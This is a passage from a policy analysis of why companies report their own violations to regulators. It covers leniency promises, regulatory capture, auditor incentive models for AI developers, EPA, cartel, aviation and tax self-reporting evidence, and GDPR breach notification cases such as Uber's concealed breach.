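Even slight doubt about a regulator's promise of leniency can stop a company from reporting. The company from the reporting condition faces a $50 million penalty, a 20 per cent chance of discovery and $4 million in scrutiny costs if it reports. If the regulator promises to charge it only $5 million, reporting costs $9 million, while staying silent costs $10 million on average. But if the company sees a 3 per cent chance that the regulator will charge the full $50 million anyway, the average cost of reporting rises to $10.35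 million and the company stays silent. If the regulator promises complete forgiveness, the company will report as long as it sees a less than 12 per cent chance of being charged the full penalty.

A regulator can also take advantage of cooperative companies without formally breaking a promise. Scholz imagines an agency that spends $100 on policing each of 100 evasive companies. When 40 begin to cooperate, policing each of those 40 takes only $80, but the agency spends the savings on policing all 100 more closely. If all 100 cooperate, each faces as much enforcement as it did when all were evading. A company that went back to evading on its own would be worse off, because the agency would use its spare resources against it.

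The simplest remedy is for the regulator to publish a policy on how it will treat companies that report. It can do this quickly, and because there are so few frontier developers, all of them would notice any departure from the policy, such as punishing a company that had come forward. But a new head of the agency can withdraw the policy, and it does not usually bind prosecutors, other agencies or people who sue. Under American environmental law, for example, a company that trusts either the federal or the state enforcers still has to consider the other. *Competing Visions* (Rechtschaffen, 2000) describes the two as battling over the future of enforcement.

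A statute is harder to withdraw and can bind the courts as well. It might grant use immunity, so that nobody can use a company's report as evidence against it. The protection could be worth little if the legislature lets prosecutors follow leads from the report to other evidence, but if it forbids this, a company might report early just to spoil a later case. The statute also has to define in advance what it protects, and it offers no protection from a foreign court.

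Companies could instead report to a separate body with no power to punish. American pilots have been able to report safety problems to NASA in confidence since 1976. Such a body can't be tempted to punish a company that reports, and it can warn others after removing the names. Even without its name, though, a frontier developer could often be identified from the details of its model. The body also couldn't stop a dangerous release without passing the report to the regulator, which is what the company wanted to avoid.

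### Capture and a third party at the table

Promises of leniency also give a company no reason to comply if the regulator never intends to be strict. A regulator is captured when it serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. Scholz's payoffs show how this could happen without bribery. Suppose officials expect political support from the industry if they are flexible, and value that support as much as a 26-ton cut in pollution. Being strict gains them only 25 tons, so they are always flexible. The company knows this and always evades. Pressure from groups that favour regulation can instead make officials better off being strict with everyone, and cooperation then fails too.

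Ayres and Braithwaite saw that capture and cooperation both depend on officials having wide discretion and dealing with the same people for years. The usual protections against capture are to rotate staff, limit their discretion and give each agency several industries to oversee, but these also make it harder to build trust. This is a serious problem for the permanent supervisors that Bennett and Wills propose for AI companies.

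One proposal, tripartite oversight, adds a public interest group to the relationship between company and regulator. The group would see everything the regulator sees, take part in negotiations and have the same right as the regulator to bring a case. Officials could still be flexible, but they would have to justify it to a group that doesn't depend on the industry's goodwill. Other groups could compete for the role, so a company would gain little by winning over the one that held it.

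The drawback for disclosure is that the company must now trust two parties. A group that can sue over what it reads may deter the reports it was meant to check, and a regulator's promise of leniency is less reassuring if the group has not made the same promise. Dangerous files could also leak from the group. A more limited version might let vetted outsiders review how officials had handled past reports, but not sue over the reports' contents. That would probably deter fewer companies from reporting, but it would also be a weaker check on regulatory capture.

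### Two models built for AI

Bova and co-authors ask how a government should pay private auditors to check AI companies. Their model has 50 auditors and 50 companies racing to bring a new AI capability to market. Companies that skip safety work move faster but risk a disaster that wipes out their gains. An auditor can invest in good methods, which in the main example catch 60 per cent of unsafe companies, or save the money and catch none. The government cannot tell which auditors have invested, but each company knows which kind it has before deciding how safe to be. An unsafe company that is caught must slow down to half the speed of a safe one.

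In the model, paying auditors for each unsafe company they catch fails because companies behave safely when they have a good auditor, so a good auditor catches nobody. An auditor who invests in good methods ends up 1 unit worse off, while a poor auditor breaks even. Over time auditors stop investing, and companies go back to being unsafe.

The alternative is to pay every auditor 1.2 units per company and take the money back if the government finds that the auditor missed unsafe behaviour. A good auditor whose companies behave safely earns 0.2 units. A poor auditor misses everything, loses its payment and earns nothing. Many auditors invest, and more companies behave safely. If companies stay unsafe whatever the auditor does, the payment is too small to keep good auditors in business, because even a good auditor misses some unsafe companies. The scheme also works only if the government can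 discover unsafe behaviour for itself.

This bears on how a government should judge its own supervisors. If it rewards them for the violations they punish, a company that reports itself is an easy target. If it funds them steadily and holds them responsible for dangers they missed, they have more reason to welcome reports. But the companies in the model cannot report anything, so it cannot show whether they would. The model also leaves out that the clawback could give auditors the same reason to keep quiet as the companies they check, because an auditor that discovered its own earlier mistake would lose money by telling the government.

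*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar race to study promises between developers. Before two developers race, each can offer to work safely, and the agreement holds only if both accept. If a developer agrees and then cuts corners, either its rival or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. A developer that refuses to commit can take risks without punishment.

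In this model, taking risks benefits the developers as a group when the danger is low and progress is valuable. At intermediate levels of danger, the group would do better with safety, but each developer gains by cutting corners. If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast as safe work, this conflict occurs when the risk of disaster is between about 33 and 78 per cent. Punishing all unsafe work helps in that range, but it also discourages risk-taking when the danger is low. Voluntary commitments largely avoid this problem. A developer willing to make a commitment works safely only if its partner makes one too, so a partner that refuses gains no head start. When punishment is weak, however, some developers make the commitment and break it.

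The model's measure of group welfare counts only the developers' gains and losses. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) warn in *Both Eyes Open*, which presents an earlier version of the auditing model, that voluntary agreements ignore harm to outsiders and so cannot replace government targets. They suggest combining voluntary agreements with government targets and having private regulators enforce the agreements, since good detection methods would make broken promises more likely to be discovered.

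A voluntary commitment could cover disclosure as well as safe work. Developers might promise to report near misses that no law mentions, and silence about one would then break an enforceable agreement. Han and colleagues do not model such a promise, and they assume that the rival or the institution sees every breach. That simplification is reasonable for conduct that others can observe, but a developer that breaks a promise to report a near miss may leave no sign that one occurred.

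## Measured effects of self-reporting programmes in other industries

Since the 1970s, American regulators have offered leniency to companies that report their own violations, so researchers can compare the models' predictions with what companies did. The most detailed evidence is on pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) records which plants disclose violations and which ones it inspects, and many plants must also report how much toxic material they release.

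### What the EPA offers

The EPA's Audit Policy, introduced in 1995 and revised in 2000, reduces penalties for companies that discover a violation themselves, disclose it promptly, correct it and take steps to prevent another. One part of an EPA penalty recovers what the company saved by breaking the rule, and the other punishes it according to how serious the violation was. The EPA waives the punitive part if the company found the violation through regular audits or a similar system, and cuts it by 75 per cent if the company found it another way. Neither reduction applies to the part that recovers savings, as Pfaff and Sanchirico point out in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004).

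Suppose a plant saved $50,000 by putting off maintenance and would face a punitive charge of $300,000 if caught. It pays $50,000 if it reports and $350,000 if the EPA catches it. Leaving aside the cost of scrutiny, reporting is cheaper on average if the chance of discovery is above about 14 per cent.

The company has 21 days from discovering a violation to disclose it. According to FindLaw's *Environmental Law News Bulletin*, the same limit applies to a newly bought plant, starting when the new owner finds the violation. The company must also disclose the violation before the government or a third party would have found it. Since the revision, an investigation at one plant does not automatically stop the company from disclosing a violation at another. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that cause serious harm. Pfaff and Sanchirico add that companies cannot rule out criminal charges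 from the EPA.

Many states went further. Pfaff and Sanchirico list 20 that had passed both immunity laws, which spare a company the penalty, and audit privilege laws, which let it keep its audit documents out of court. *Looking for Trouble?*, NMFRC's guide for metal finishers, reports that the EPA firmly opposed these laws and that more than 1,150 companies had used the EPA's own policy to disclose possible violations at more than 5,400 facilities.

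Those totals overstate the programme's success. Pfaff and Sanchirico compared the violations that companies disclosed with those the EPA found itself, and the disclosed ones were typically minor. Many were failures to file a report or keep a record. A programme can therefore receive thousands of disclosures without uncovering the worst violations.

### Which companies confess

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied what made facilities more likely to report themselves under the Audit Policy, first in a working paper, *Turning Themselves In*, and then in *Coerced Confessions* (2008). They combined records of disclosures with records of inspections, enforcement actions and state laws. Facilities disclosed more often if the EPA had recently inspected them, taken action against them or singled them out for closer scrutiny. Larger facilities also disclosed more.

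Facilities were also more likely to disclose in states that gave them immunity, although the working paper describes the evidence for this as limited. Audit privilege had no visible effect, perhaps because a company that reports a violation has already given up most of the secrecy that privilege protects. These results fit the simple reporting condition, because immunity reduces the penalty for reporting and an inspection reminds managers that someone may find what they are hiding.

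The main weakness is that EPA inspectors tend to visit plants they suspect, and those plants may simply have more violations to disclose. An inspection can also teach managers about rules they did not know they were breaking, so they may report because they have learned something rather than out of fear. Studies of this kind can adjust for a plant's size and record, but not for everything an inspector knows about it.

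Stretesky reached the opposite conclusion about enforcement in *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment*. He compared all 551 companies that used the Audit Policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 companies that had not used it but whose violations the authorities had discovered. He found no evidence that inspections or enforcement increased disclosure, and concluded that the EPA could do relatively little to encourage it.

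The choice of comparison group may explain the difference. Companies usually get caught because somebody inspected them, so Stretesky's comparison group probably contains unusually many closely watched companies. If inspections lead companies to disclose violations but also catch those that don't, both groups will have been inspected often, and the effect on disclosure will be hard to see. Short and Toffel's comparison is better suited to the question. Stretesky does agree with them that larger companies disclose more, and with Pfaff and Sanchirico that most disclosures concern paperwork.

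Pfarrer et al. followed more than 2,500 public companies over eight years, 170 of which voluntarily corrected earnings figures they had misstated. Companies were more likely to come forward under informal pressure from others in their industry, and less likely to do so in response to formal regulatory sanctions. One possible reason is that correcting the accounts exposes a company to shareholder lawsuits, which the regulator cannot promise to prevent. If so, a crackdown could make admitting an error seem more dangerous without making the error much easier to find. Pfarrer et al. could not count the companies that misstated their earnings and never told anyone, which limits what the study can show about non-disclosure.

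### Which companies keep their promises

A company that uses the Audit Policy also promises to police itself better in future. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) examined whether companies kept this promise, using data from 1993 to 2003 on industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, the main American law on air pollution. Facilities were more likely to keep the promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions or had poor compliance records.

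In Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else*, Short's own summary is that watching companies works better than warning them. This is consistent with the 2008 finding that enforcement leads companies to confess, because a company can confess without improving. It can confess to a missing permit by sending a letter, perhaps mainly to satisfy an official who has threatened it. Auditing itself properly for years takes money, competent staff and managers who want to know the results, and a threat may produce none of these.

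Inspections encourage companies to report violations that they expect officials to find anyway, and later help officials notice if a company's new audit programme exists only on paper. Short and Toffel also think that heavy-handed threats can weaken managers' own sense that they ought to comply. The data could also reflect differences in which companies report. Those that come forward without a threat were probably already keener to improve, and a threat may bring in reluctant companies without making any company more reluctant.

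Which explanation is right matters less if the regulator mainly wants the information. A grudging report of a dangerous flaw is still useful, because officials can warn others about it. But they shouldn't take the report as proof that the company has changed.

### What companies get for confessing

The last of the three studies, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), followed facilities after they disclosed violations and compared them with others that had not. The facilities that reported themselves went on to comply better and pollute less. Regulators also shifted enforcement away from them, so disclosing brought a company less scrutiny as well as a smaller penalty.

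An earlier draft of the study, from 2008, was less encouraging. Facilities with clean records had fewer of the abnormal events, such as equipment failures, that release toxic pollution, and inspectors visited them less often. Among facilities with bad records, Toffel and Short found no evidence of improvement, and regulators did not significantly reduce their scrutiny. These results suggest that regulators were good at judging which self-reports to trust, but that the policy did little to improve the facilities that most needed to change.

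The draft also explains why a regulator might learn more from a confession than from an ordinary pledge. Many voluntary programmes cost companies almost nothing to join, so membership doesn't show which companies are careful. The EPA advertised its waste reduction programme as free and let companies choose how much to spend on it. In another programme, it gave participants motivational posters, flags and press release templates. Toffel and Short cite a review of many such programmes, which found that participants did no better than other companies. Admitting a violation has more serious consequences than signing a pledge, so a company with a great deal to hide is less likely to do it.

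The programme may not have caused the improvement, though. A new plant manager might report a predecessor's violations and repair the equipment in the same year, in which case the plant would have improved even without the Audit Policy. Toffel and Short's argument requires only the weaker claim that self-reporting is a good indicator of how a plant will behave, which an agency can use to decide where to send its inspectors.

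Lighter scrutiny is still a risky reward for self-reporting. If companies keep their promises because an agency is watching, they lose that reason when it stops. A small confession may also hide a large violation, and evidence from American hazardous waste plants gives this worry some support. Plants that disclosed violations faced fewer inspections afterwards, and the reduction was larger for plants with poor records. The agency can limit the problem by cutting the penalty for a reported violation while continuing to inspect the plant.

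### Cartels and the race to confess

A cartel, in which competitors agree to fix prices, is a secret shared by several companies, whereas a pollution violation is usually known to only one. Each cartel member therefore has to worry that another will confess first. In August 1993 the US Department of Justice began to guarantee that the first member to confess before an investigation started, and any of its executives who cooperated, would escape criminal prosecution. Later members got no such guarantee. Under the previous policy, from 1978, prosecutors decided case by case, and about one company a year applied. The department says applications rose to more than one a month after the change.

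Nobody can count the cartels that remain secret, so a rise in applications does not show that fewer companies fix prices. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) addresses this problem by examining how the number of cartel discoveries changed after the reform, using every criminal charge that the department brought against cartels over 20 years.

Suppose, for illustration, that ten cartels form each year and the authorities catch a fifth of all existing cartels each year. There will then be about 50 cartels at any time and ten discoveries a year. If leniency raises the share caught by 62 per cent, to about 32 per cent, the authorities will discover 16 cartels in the first year, but discoveries will gradually fall back to ten a year as fewer hidden cartels remain. Discoveries will settle below ten only if fewer cartels form. A jump in discoveries is therefore a sign of better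 detection, and a later fall below the starting level is a sign of deterrence.

Miller found that cartel discoveries jumped after the leniency reform and later fell. He estimated that leniency had raised the rate of detection by 62 per cent and reduced the rate at which cartels formed by 59 per cent. But he had no comparison group of cartels unaffected by the reform, and in the same years prosecutors began to pursue international cartels and win much larger fines. The later fall could also mean that the surviving cartels had learned to hide better. Brenner's *An Empirical Study of the European Corporate Leniency Program* (2009) found that the European Union's 1996 policy shortened investigations by about a year and a half, but found no clear evidence that it deterred cartels.

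Researchers can separate the effects of fines and leniency more cleanly in a laboratory. In *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni et al., 2012), pairs of participants ran competing firms and could secretly agree on prices. In some versions of the game, an authority might discover the agreement and fine both players. In others, a player who reported the agreement escaped the fine, and in still others that player also received a reward.

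Fines alone led participants to form fewer cartels, but prices in the remaining cartels rose. Some participants reported an agreement to punish a partner who had cheated, even though they would be fined themselves, and this helped deter cheating in the other cartels. Leniency deterred more cartels than fines alone, but those that formed were more stable. Prices fell to the competitive level only when the authority paid a reward for reporting.

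The same team then varied the size of the fine and the chance of detection in *Trust, Leniency, and Deterrence* (2015). When leniency was available, a high fine deterred cartels even if the authority had no chance of finding them by itself, because participants feared that their partners would report. Without leniency, the authority's own chance of detection mattered much more. Leniency can therefore partly replace inspection, but only where someone else knows about the violation and gains by reporting it. Participants in both experiments played for small sums and had no lawyers, careers or later lawsuits to consider.

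### Aviation's protection for reporters and the Southwest case

The United States has separate programmes to protect individuals and companies that report aviation safety problems. A pilot, mechanic or air traffic controller can report a safety problem to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes the reporter's name before sharing the report, and the FAA may not use the report to punish that person unless the report concerns an accident or a crime.

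A pilot who reports an event also gets some protection if the FAA learns of it from another source. The FAA can still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if they sent the report within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately and have a clean record for the previous five years. Pilots therefore have a reason to report promptly even if they think nobody noticed. They can also report a confusing runway sign or a near collision in which nobody broke a rule.

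Under the FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, which began in 1990, an airline that reports its own violation can receive a letter of correction instead of a fine. To qualify, the airline must report the violation before the FAA discovers it, and the violation must have been inadvertent. The airline must also agree to a lasting remedy and stop the violation immediately, which protects passengers while it and the FAA work out what went wrong.

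In March 2007, Southwest Airlines used the programme to tell the FAA that it had missed compulsory checks for fuselage cracks on 46 Boeing 737s. The FAA supervisor responsible for the airline's maintenance accepted the disclosure but let the aircraft keep flying while Southwest caught up on the checks. By the FAA's count, the aircraft had already made nearly 60,000 flights without the checks, and they made another 1,451 in the nine days after the disclosure began. Six of the aircraft had cracks.

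FAA inspectors Bobby Boutris and Douglas Peters took the case to Congress. Boutris testified in April 2008 that he had warned about Southwest's maintenance records for years and that his supervisor had not acted. The Transportation Department's inspector general told the same hearing that the FAA office had developed an overly collaborative relationship with the airline. A former FAA inspector who had worked under the supervisor was managing Southwest's dealings with the agency, and the FAA had not reviewed the airline's system for complying with safety orders since 1999. The FAA proposed a fine of $10.2 million, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million.

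The case is a clear example of the regulatory capture that Ayres and Braithwaite feared, but the airline did disclose the problem. The failure came afterwards, when an official who could have grounded the aircraft did not. If the FAA had judged its programme by the number of disclosures, it would have counted this one as a success. The fine does not show that the FAA broke its promise of leniency, which depended on the airline stopping the violation at once.

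The failure also disrupted other airlines. The FAA ordered checks on whether carriers were following its safety directives, and in April 2008 American Airlines cancelled more than 3,000 flights to inspect wiring. The agency later barred inspectors who left from representing an airline they had overseen until two years after their departure. One case cannot show how often friendly supervision goes wrong, and better reporting is only one of many possible reasons for the long decline in airline accidents. But the Southwest case does show why an official other than the company's regular contact should decide what happens after a serious disclosure.

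### Which companies choose openness with the tax authority

Large American companies can choose how closely the government supervises their taxes, a choice companies rarely have with regulators. Under the Compliance Assurance Process, which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) started in 2005, a company shows officials its important transactions as they happen. The two sides try to agree on the tax due before the company files its return. In an ordinary audit, officials examine the return after it is filed, and the company may wait years to learn whether they will accept it.

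The company gives up any chance that officials will overlook a doubtful claim, and in return it learns early what it owes. Most of the hard cases it volunteers are disputes about what the law means rather than clear violations. This arrangement is close to the transparent relationship that supporters of cooperative supervision want for AI.

In *Tax Uncertainty and Voluntary Real-Time Tax Audits*, Beck and Lisowsky (2014) examined which companies volunteered for real-time audits. They used the reserve that companies must set aside for tax claims the authorities may reject, which indicates how much a company has at stake if officials look closely. Companies with moderate reserves were more likely to join than those with small or large ones.

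A company with few doubtful claims gains too little from early answers to justify the extra work. One with many aggressive claims could lose a lot by showing them to officials who might otherwise miss them. Companies in the middle have enough uncertainty to want it settled, but not too much to lose. Reserves are an imperfect measure because managers have some freedom in setting them, and a large reserve may reflect caution rather than aggression. The IRS also decides which applicants to accept, so participation does not depend on companies' choices alone.

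### What carries over to AI

The pollution results depend on inspections taking place. Hanna and Oliva (2010), in *The Impact of Inspections on Plant-Level Air Emissions*, estimated that manufacturing plants received about 20,000 inspections a year under the Clean Air Act, and that a plant's emissions fell by about 15 per cent after one. A plant manager can judge the chance of an inspection from experience, but an AI developer in Europe cannot yet do so because enforcement of the AI Act is so new. The finding that surveillance encourages companies to report and to keep their promises probably applies to developers too, but a large maximum fine will not have the same effect without inspections.

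The plants in these studies also usually knew what counted as a violation. A manager who finds that the plant never filed a form can look up the rule and the penalty discount, but an AI developer with an alarming test result often has no such rule to consult. NASA's reporting system and the IRS programme are closer to the developer's situation, because people use them to report hazards and doubtful cases as well as violations. Both offer something definite in return. The IRS programme gives an early answer on tax, and the equivalent for a developer might be a quick decision on whether it can release a model.

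Leniency's effect on cartels depends on other people knowing the secret and being able to report it first. If a developer's AI agents break into another company's systems, the victim knows and may go to the authorities, so a reduced penalty for the first report could prompt the developer to report quickly. If a private test produces a bad result, nobody will report it before the developer does unless an employee or outside tester is willing to speak.

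The EPA also oversees thousands of plants, so when it inspects an honest plant less often, it can send the inspectors to a worse one. An AI regulator with five or ten developers to watch would free up little inspection time by leaving one of them alone, and could miss something much more dangerous than late paperwork. It would also have too few companies to repeat Short and Toffel's comparisons.

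The tax evidence raises a problem for proposals to make close supervision of AI voluntary. If developers behave like the companies that Beck and Lisowsky studied, those with moderate problems will join and those with the most to hide will stay out. A regulator could make supervision compulsory for all frontier developers, or discourage them from staying out by inspecting those that do, but either would require powers that don't depend on the developer's consent.

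## Data breach notification: reporting rates and penalties for silence

The American tax programme lets companies choose whether to be open, but the GDPR requires them to report data breaches. European authorities received an average of 443 reports a day in the year to January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026). Authorities have fined companies that reported late, and an American court has convicted a manager who hid a breach.

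### How a report affects a fine

The GDPR's 72-hour limit means a company often has to report before it knows exactly what happened, but the company can send the first facts at once and the rest in stages. It must also keep a record of every breach, including those it considers too minor to report, and the authority can inspect that record later. To hide a breach, a company therefore has to leave it out of the record or describe it there as harmless.

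A company with sound security can be breached by a skilled hacker without breaking any rule, so it risks little by reporting the attack. If its security was poor, the report gives the authority a reason to examine it and perhaps impose a fine. The maximum fine for failing to report is €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, half the maximum for the most serious violations.

Article 83(2) of the GDPR requires authorities setting a fine to consider, among other factors, how well the company cooperated and how the authority learned of the violation, in particular whether the company reported it. The European Data Protection Board, in which the national authorities sit, interprets these two factors narrowly in its 2023 guidelines on fines. It treats a breach notification as neutral because the law already requires it, and ordinary cooperation as neutral for the same reason. A company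 can earn a reduction by disclosing a violation it had no duty to report, or by doing more than the law requires to help the authority and limit the harm.

European law therefore relies on a penalty for silence and offers little discount for a timely report. The company must also consider that its customers may sue, whatever the authority decides. DLA Piper describes a 2025 ruling by the EU's highest court that fear or annoyance can count as damage if the customer proves it. The same year, the English Court of Appeal held that such claims need not reach a minimum level of seriousness.

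### The proposal to relax the duty

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to relax the notification duty as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Companies would have 96 hours instead of 72 to report a breach, and would have to report only those likely to create a high risk for people. They would use a common form and a single EU portal. DLA Piper thinks authorities have more notifications than they can handle and want to concentrate on the serious ones.

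The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. It kept the higher threshold and the 96-hour deadline but replaced the EU portal with an entry point in each country, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). In late November, the European Parliament had still not adopted its position, which was holding up negotiations, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). The 72-hour rule was still in force.

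A single form would save companies work, but White & Case (2026) warns that once a company files a notification, regulators in several member states may still start proceedings over the same facts. The higher threshold would also allow more companies to stay silent lawfully, so an authority that heard nothing would find it harder to tell whether a company had suffered no breach, had suffered one of moderate risk, or was hiding a serious one.

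### What the counts show

The table gives DLA Piper's figures for 12 countries. The notifications cover the year to 27 January 2026, and the fines cover every kind of GDPR violation since May 2018.

| Country | Notifications | Per 100,000 people | Total GDPR fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 39,773 | 223.8 | €350 million |
| Denmark | 9,982 | 167.1 | €0.9 million |
| Finland | 7,453 | 132.5 | €11 million |
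| Ireland | 5,906 | 112.9 | €4,039 million |
| Sweden | 8,765 | 82.8 | €28 million |
| Poland | 19,065 | 49.3 | €22 million |
| Germany | 34,467 | 41.0 | €137 million |
| Austria | 1,695 | 18.9 | €45 million |
| United Kingdom | 10,603 | 15.5 | €90 million |
| France | 9,335 | 13.7 | €1,127 million |
| Spain | 3,033 | 6.4 | €135 million |
| Italy | 2,465 | 4.0 | €277 million |

These counts are rough. Several authorities, including those in Germany, the Netherlands and Italy, had not published figures for the whole period, so DLA Piper extrapolated from partial figures. Ireland's authority counted about 7,800 valid notifications in 2024, while DLA Piper gives 5,730 for almost the same twelve months.

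Even a perfect count of reports would not show what share of breaches companies report, because the authority does not know how many breaches occur. It would receive 600 reports if companies reported 60 per cent of 1,000 breaches or 30 per cent of 2,000. Reports per day rose by 22 per cent in the latest year. DLA Piper suggests that more cyberattacks may have led to more breaches, and that new laws and press coverage may have made companies more willing to report them.

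To estimate the share of breaches that companies report, an authority needs a second source. Suppose it receives 400 reports in a year, while security researchers find 100 breaches by watching the websites where criminals publish stolen data. If 30 of those 100 were also reported, companies seem to report about 30 per cent of breaches, which would put the total at roughly 1,330. The true share is probably lower, because a company has more reason to report a breach that outsiders can see. Random checks of companies' breach records would catch some breaches whose data criminals never publish, but would miss any that a company had left out of its records.

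Differences between countries are therefore hard to interpret. Dutch organisations report 55 times as often per person as Italian ones, but they surely don't suffer 55 times as many breaches. The Netherlands has required notification since 2016, two years before the GDPR applied, so its organisations have had longer to get used to reporting. Many Dutch reports concern small mistakes, such as letters sent to the wrong address. Ireland's count includes breaches at American technology companies with their European headquarters there.

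The comparison gives some reason to doubt that companies report because of large fines. Denmark's data protection authority has to ask the courts to impose fines. The courts have ordered less than €1 million in total, yet Danish organisations report about 40 times as many breaches per person as Italian ones. But total fines are a poor measure of the threat to an ordinary company. A few cases against large technology companies account for most of the Irish total, and a local firm may take little notice of them.

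### Germany's limit on using a report

Germany offers something close to use immunity. Under section 43(4) of its Federal Data Protection Act, an authority may use a company's breach notification against it in proceedings for a fine only if the company agrees. Another provision extends this protection to criminal cases. The aim is to avoid forcing anyone to choose between breaking a duty to report and supplying evidence against themselves.

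Despite this protection, an authority can still order a company to improve its security, and customers can still sue. Lawyers disagree about whether officials may follow leads from a notification to other evidence, and whether a national parliament may restrict EU law in this way. A company that reports a breach can also still be fined. In 2018 the chat service Knuddels told the authority in Baden-Württemberg that hackers had stolen the details of about 330,000 users. The authority found that the company had stored passwords without encryption and fined it €20,000. Officials said the fine was low partly because of the company's exemplary cooperation.

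If the German rule had a large effect, Germany should have an unusually high reporting rate. It comes tenth of 31 countries in DLA Piper's ranking, and whether the rule appears to work depends largely on which neighbour Germany is compared with. Germany reports about twice as many breaches per person as Austria, which has a similar legal tradition, and three times as many as France. But Poland reports more than Germany, and the Netherlands reports more than five times as many, although the Dutch authority has fined a company over a breach that the company itself reported.

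Many other differences between countries could hide an effect or create a false one, including how many companies they have, how often criminals attack those companies, how simple the reporting form is and how the authority advises companies to judge risk. Germany also divides the work among federal and state authorities, which may count differently. Comparing over time is also difficult because German law has had a similar protection since 2009, when it introduced a narrower notification duty, and the GDPR later widened the duty and raised the fines at the same time. The counts therefore provide no good evidence that the rule increases reporting, but they don't rule it out.

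A fairer test would look only at breaches that outsiders discovered, and compare the share that companies had already reported in Germany with the share elsewhere. It would also matter whether German companies knew about the rule. Companies still face the threat of discovery, because an authority can use evidence it obtains without a notification. DLA Piper describes a €30 million security fine against a German telecommunications company in 2025, in a case that began when outsiders contacted the federal authority.

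### Uber's hidden breach

In 2016 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, was investigating data security at the ride company Uber after an earlier breach. Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, testified to the agency under oath on 4 November. Ten days later he learned that hackers had broken in again by a similar route and copied data on 57 million passengers and drivers, including about 600,000 driving licence numbers.

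Uber told neither the FTC nor the people affected. It paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant for researchers who report software flaws, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. The hackers went on to attack another company. Uber disclosed the breach a year later, after a new chief executive took over and ordered an investigation.

Uber then paid $148 million to settle with the American states. Britain fined it £385,000 and France €400,000 for poor security, and the Netherlands fined it €600,000 for reporting late. A jury convicted Sullivan in October 2022 of obstructing the FTC and concealing a crime. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025. Uber itself avoided prosecution by admitting what its staff had done, and prosecutors gave it credit for the new management's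 disclosure.

The FTC investigation gave Sullivan a reason to hide the breach. Disclosing a second break-in so similar to the first would have cast doubt on what he had just told the agency about Uber's security, and might have delayed a settlement. According to evidence at his trial, he told a subordinate that they could not let the news get out. The investigation made disclosure more embarrassing for him and more damaging for Uber, so it increased the harm from reporting in the reporting condition.

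It should also have increased the expected sanction for silence, since obstructing the agency was punishable by up to five years in prison. But the chance of discovery must have seemed low once the hackers had taken the money and signed. If Uber's managers had foreseen the $148 million settlement but put the chance of discovery at 5 per cent, the expected sanction would have been $7.4 million. A company that depended on investors' confidence might well have paid more than that to avoid the publicity. The FTC itself generally cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind.

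The investigation probably gave Uber a motive to hide the breach, and the low risk of discovery made hiding it seem worthwhile. Uber might have hidden the breach even if it had not been under investigation, as many other companies have. But the case does show that questioning a company about one incident is risky unless officials can easily discover later concealment, for example through direct access to the company's security logs.

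Sullivan's interests also differed from Uber's. He stood to lose personally from disclosure in 2016, while the new chief executive, who had no part in the decision, could blame his predecessors. A fine on the company may do little to influence the person who decides whether to report. Sullivan's conviction makes concealment riskier for other security chiefs.

### Fines for lateness and reductions for cooperation

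Authorities have seldom punished lateness severely. On 3 January 2019, staff at Twitter's American parent company recognised a flaw that had made some users' private posts public, but the Irish subsidiary responsible for European data did not report it until 8 January. In 2020 Ireland fined the subsidiary €450,000, against a maximum of about $60 million, for reporting two days late and keeping poor records.

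The Dutch authority fined the travel site Booking.com €475,000 for reporting 22 days late. Criminals had tricked hotel staff into giving them access to the bookings of more than 4,000 people, some of which included credit card details. The fine was similar to Twitter's, although the delay was eleven times as long. The cases differed in too many other ways to show how the length of a delay affects the fine.

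Companies pay far more for security failings than for failing to report breaches properly. In 2024 Ireland fined Meta €251 million over a 2018 breach at Facebook, but only €11 million of this was for an incomplete notification and poor records. British Airways reported an attack to Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) in September 2018, one day after an outsider had alerted the airline. The ICO started with a fine of £30 million and took off £6 million for the airline's prompt notification, cooperation and other mitigating factors. It took off another £4 million because of the pandemic, leaving a fine of £20 million. The ICO had first proposed £183 million, but most of the reduction from that figure came from a change in how it calculated the fine.

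The British Airways figures illustrate how weak such a discount is. Suppose a company with a similar breach would pay £24 million if it reported, and £30.5 million if it stayed silent and the authority found out. The higher figure includes a £500,000 charge for silence, about as large as the Dutch and Irish fines. Assuming that either a report or a discovery would certainly lead to a fine, the company does better to report only if it puts the chance of discovery above 79 per cent. British Airways may well have put it that high, since an outsider already knew about the breach.

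Authorities fine only a small fraction of the companies that report. If an honest report carried a one-in-ten risk of the £24 million fine, reporting would cost £2.4 million on average. If half of discovered concealments led to the £30.5 million fine, reporting would be worthwhile whenever the chance of discovery was above about 16 per cent. A company's decision may therefore depend more on whether the authority usually spares companies that report honestly than on the size of the discount.

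Later British cases ended with larger reductions. The ICO first proposed to fine the outsourcing company Capita £45 million over a 2023 attack that exposed the data of more than six million people. In October 2025 it settled for £14 million, taking account of Capita's improved security, its support for victims and its work with other regulators. Capita admitted liability and agreed not to appeal. Advanced, a software supplier to the health service, paid £3.07 million after the ICO had proposed £6.09 million. Both companies also argued against the proposed fines, so it is impossible to say how much they saved by cooperating.

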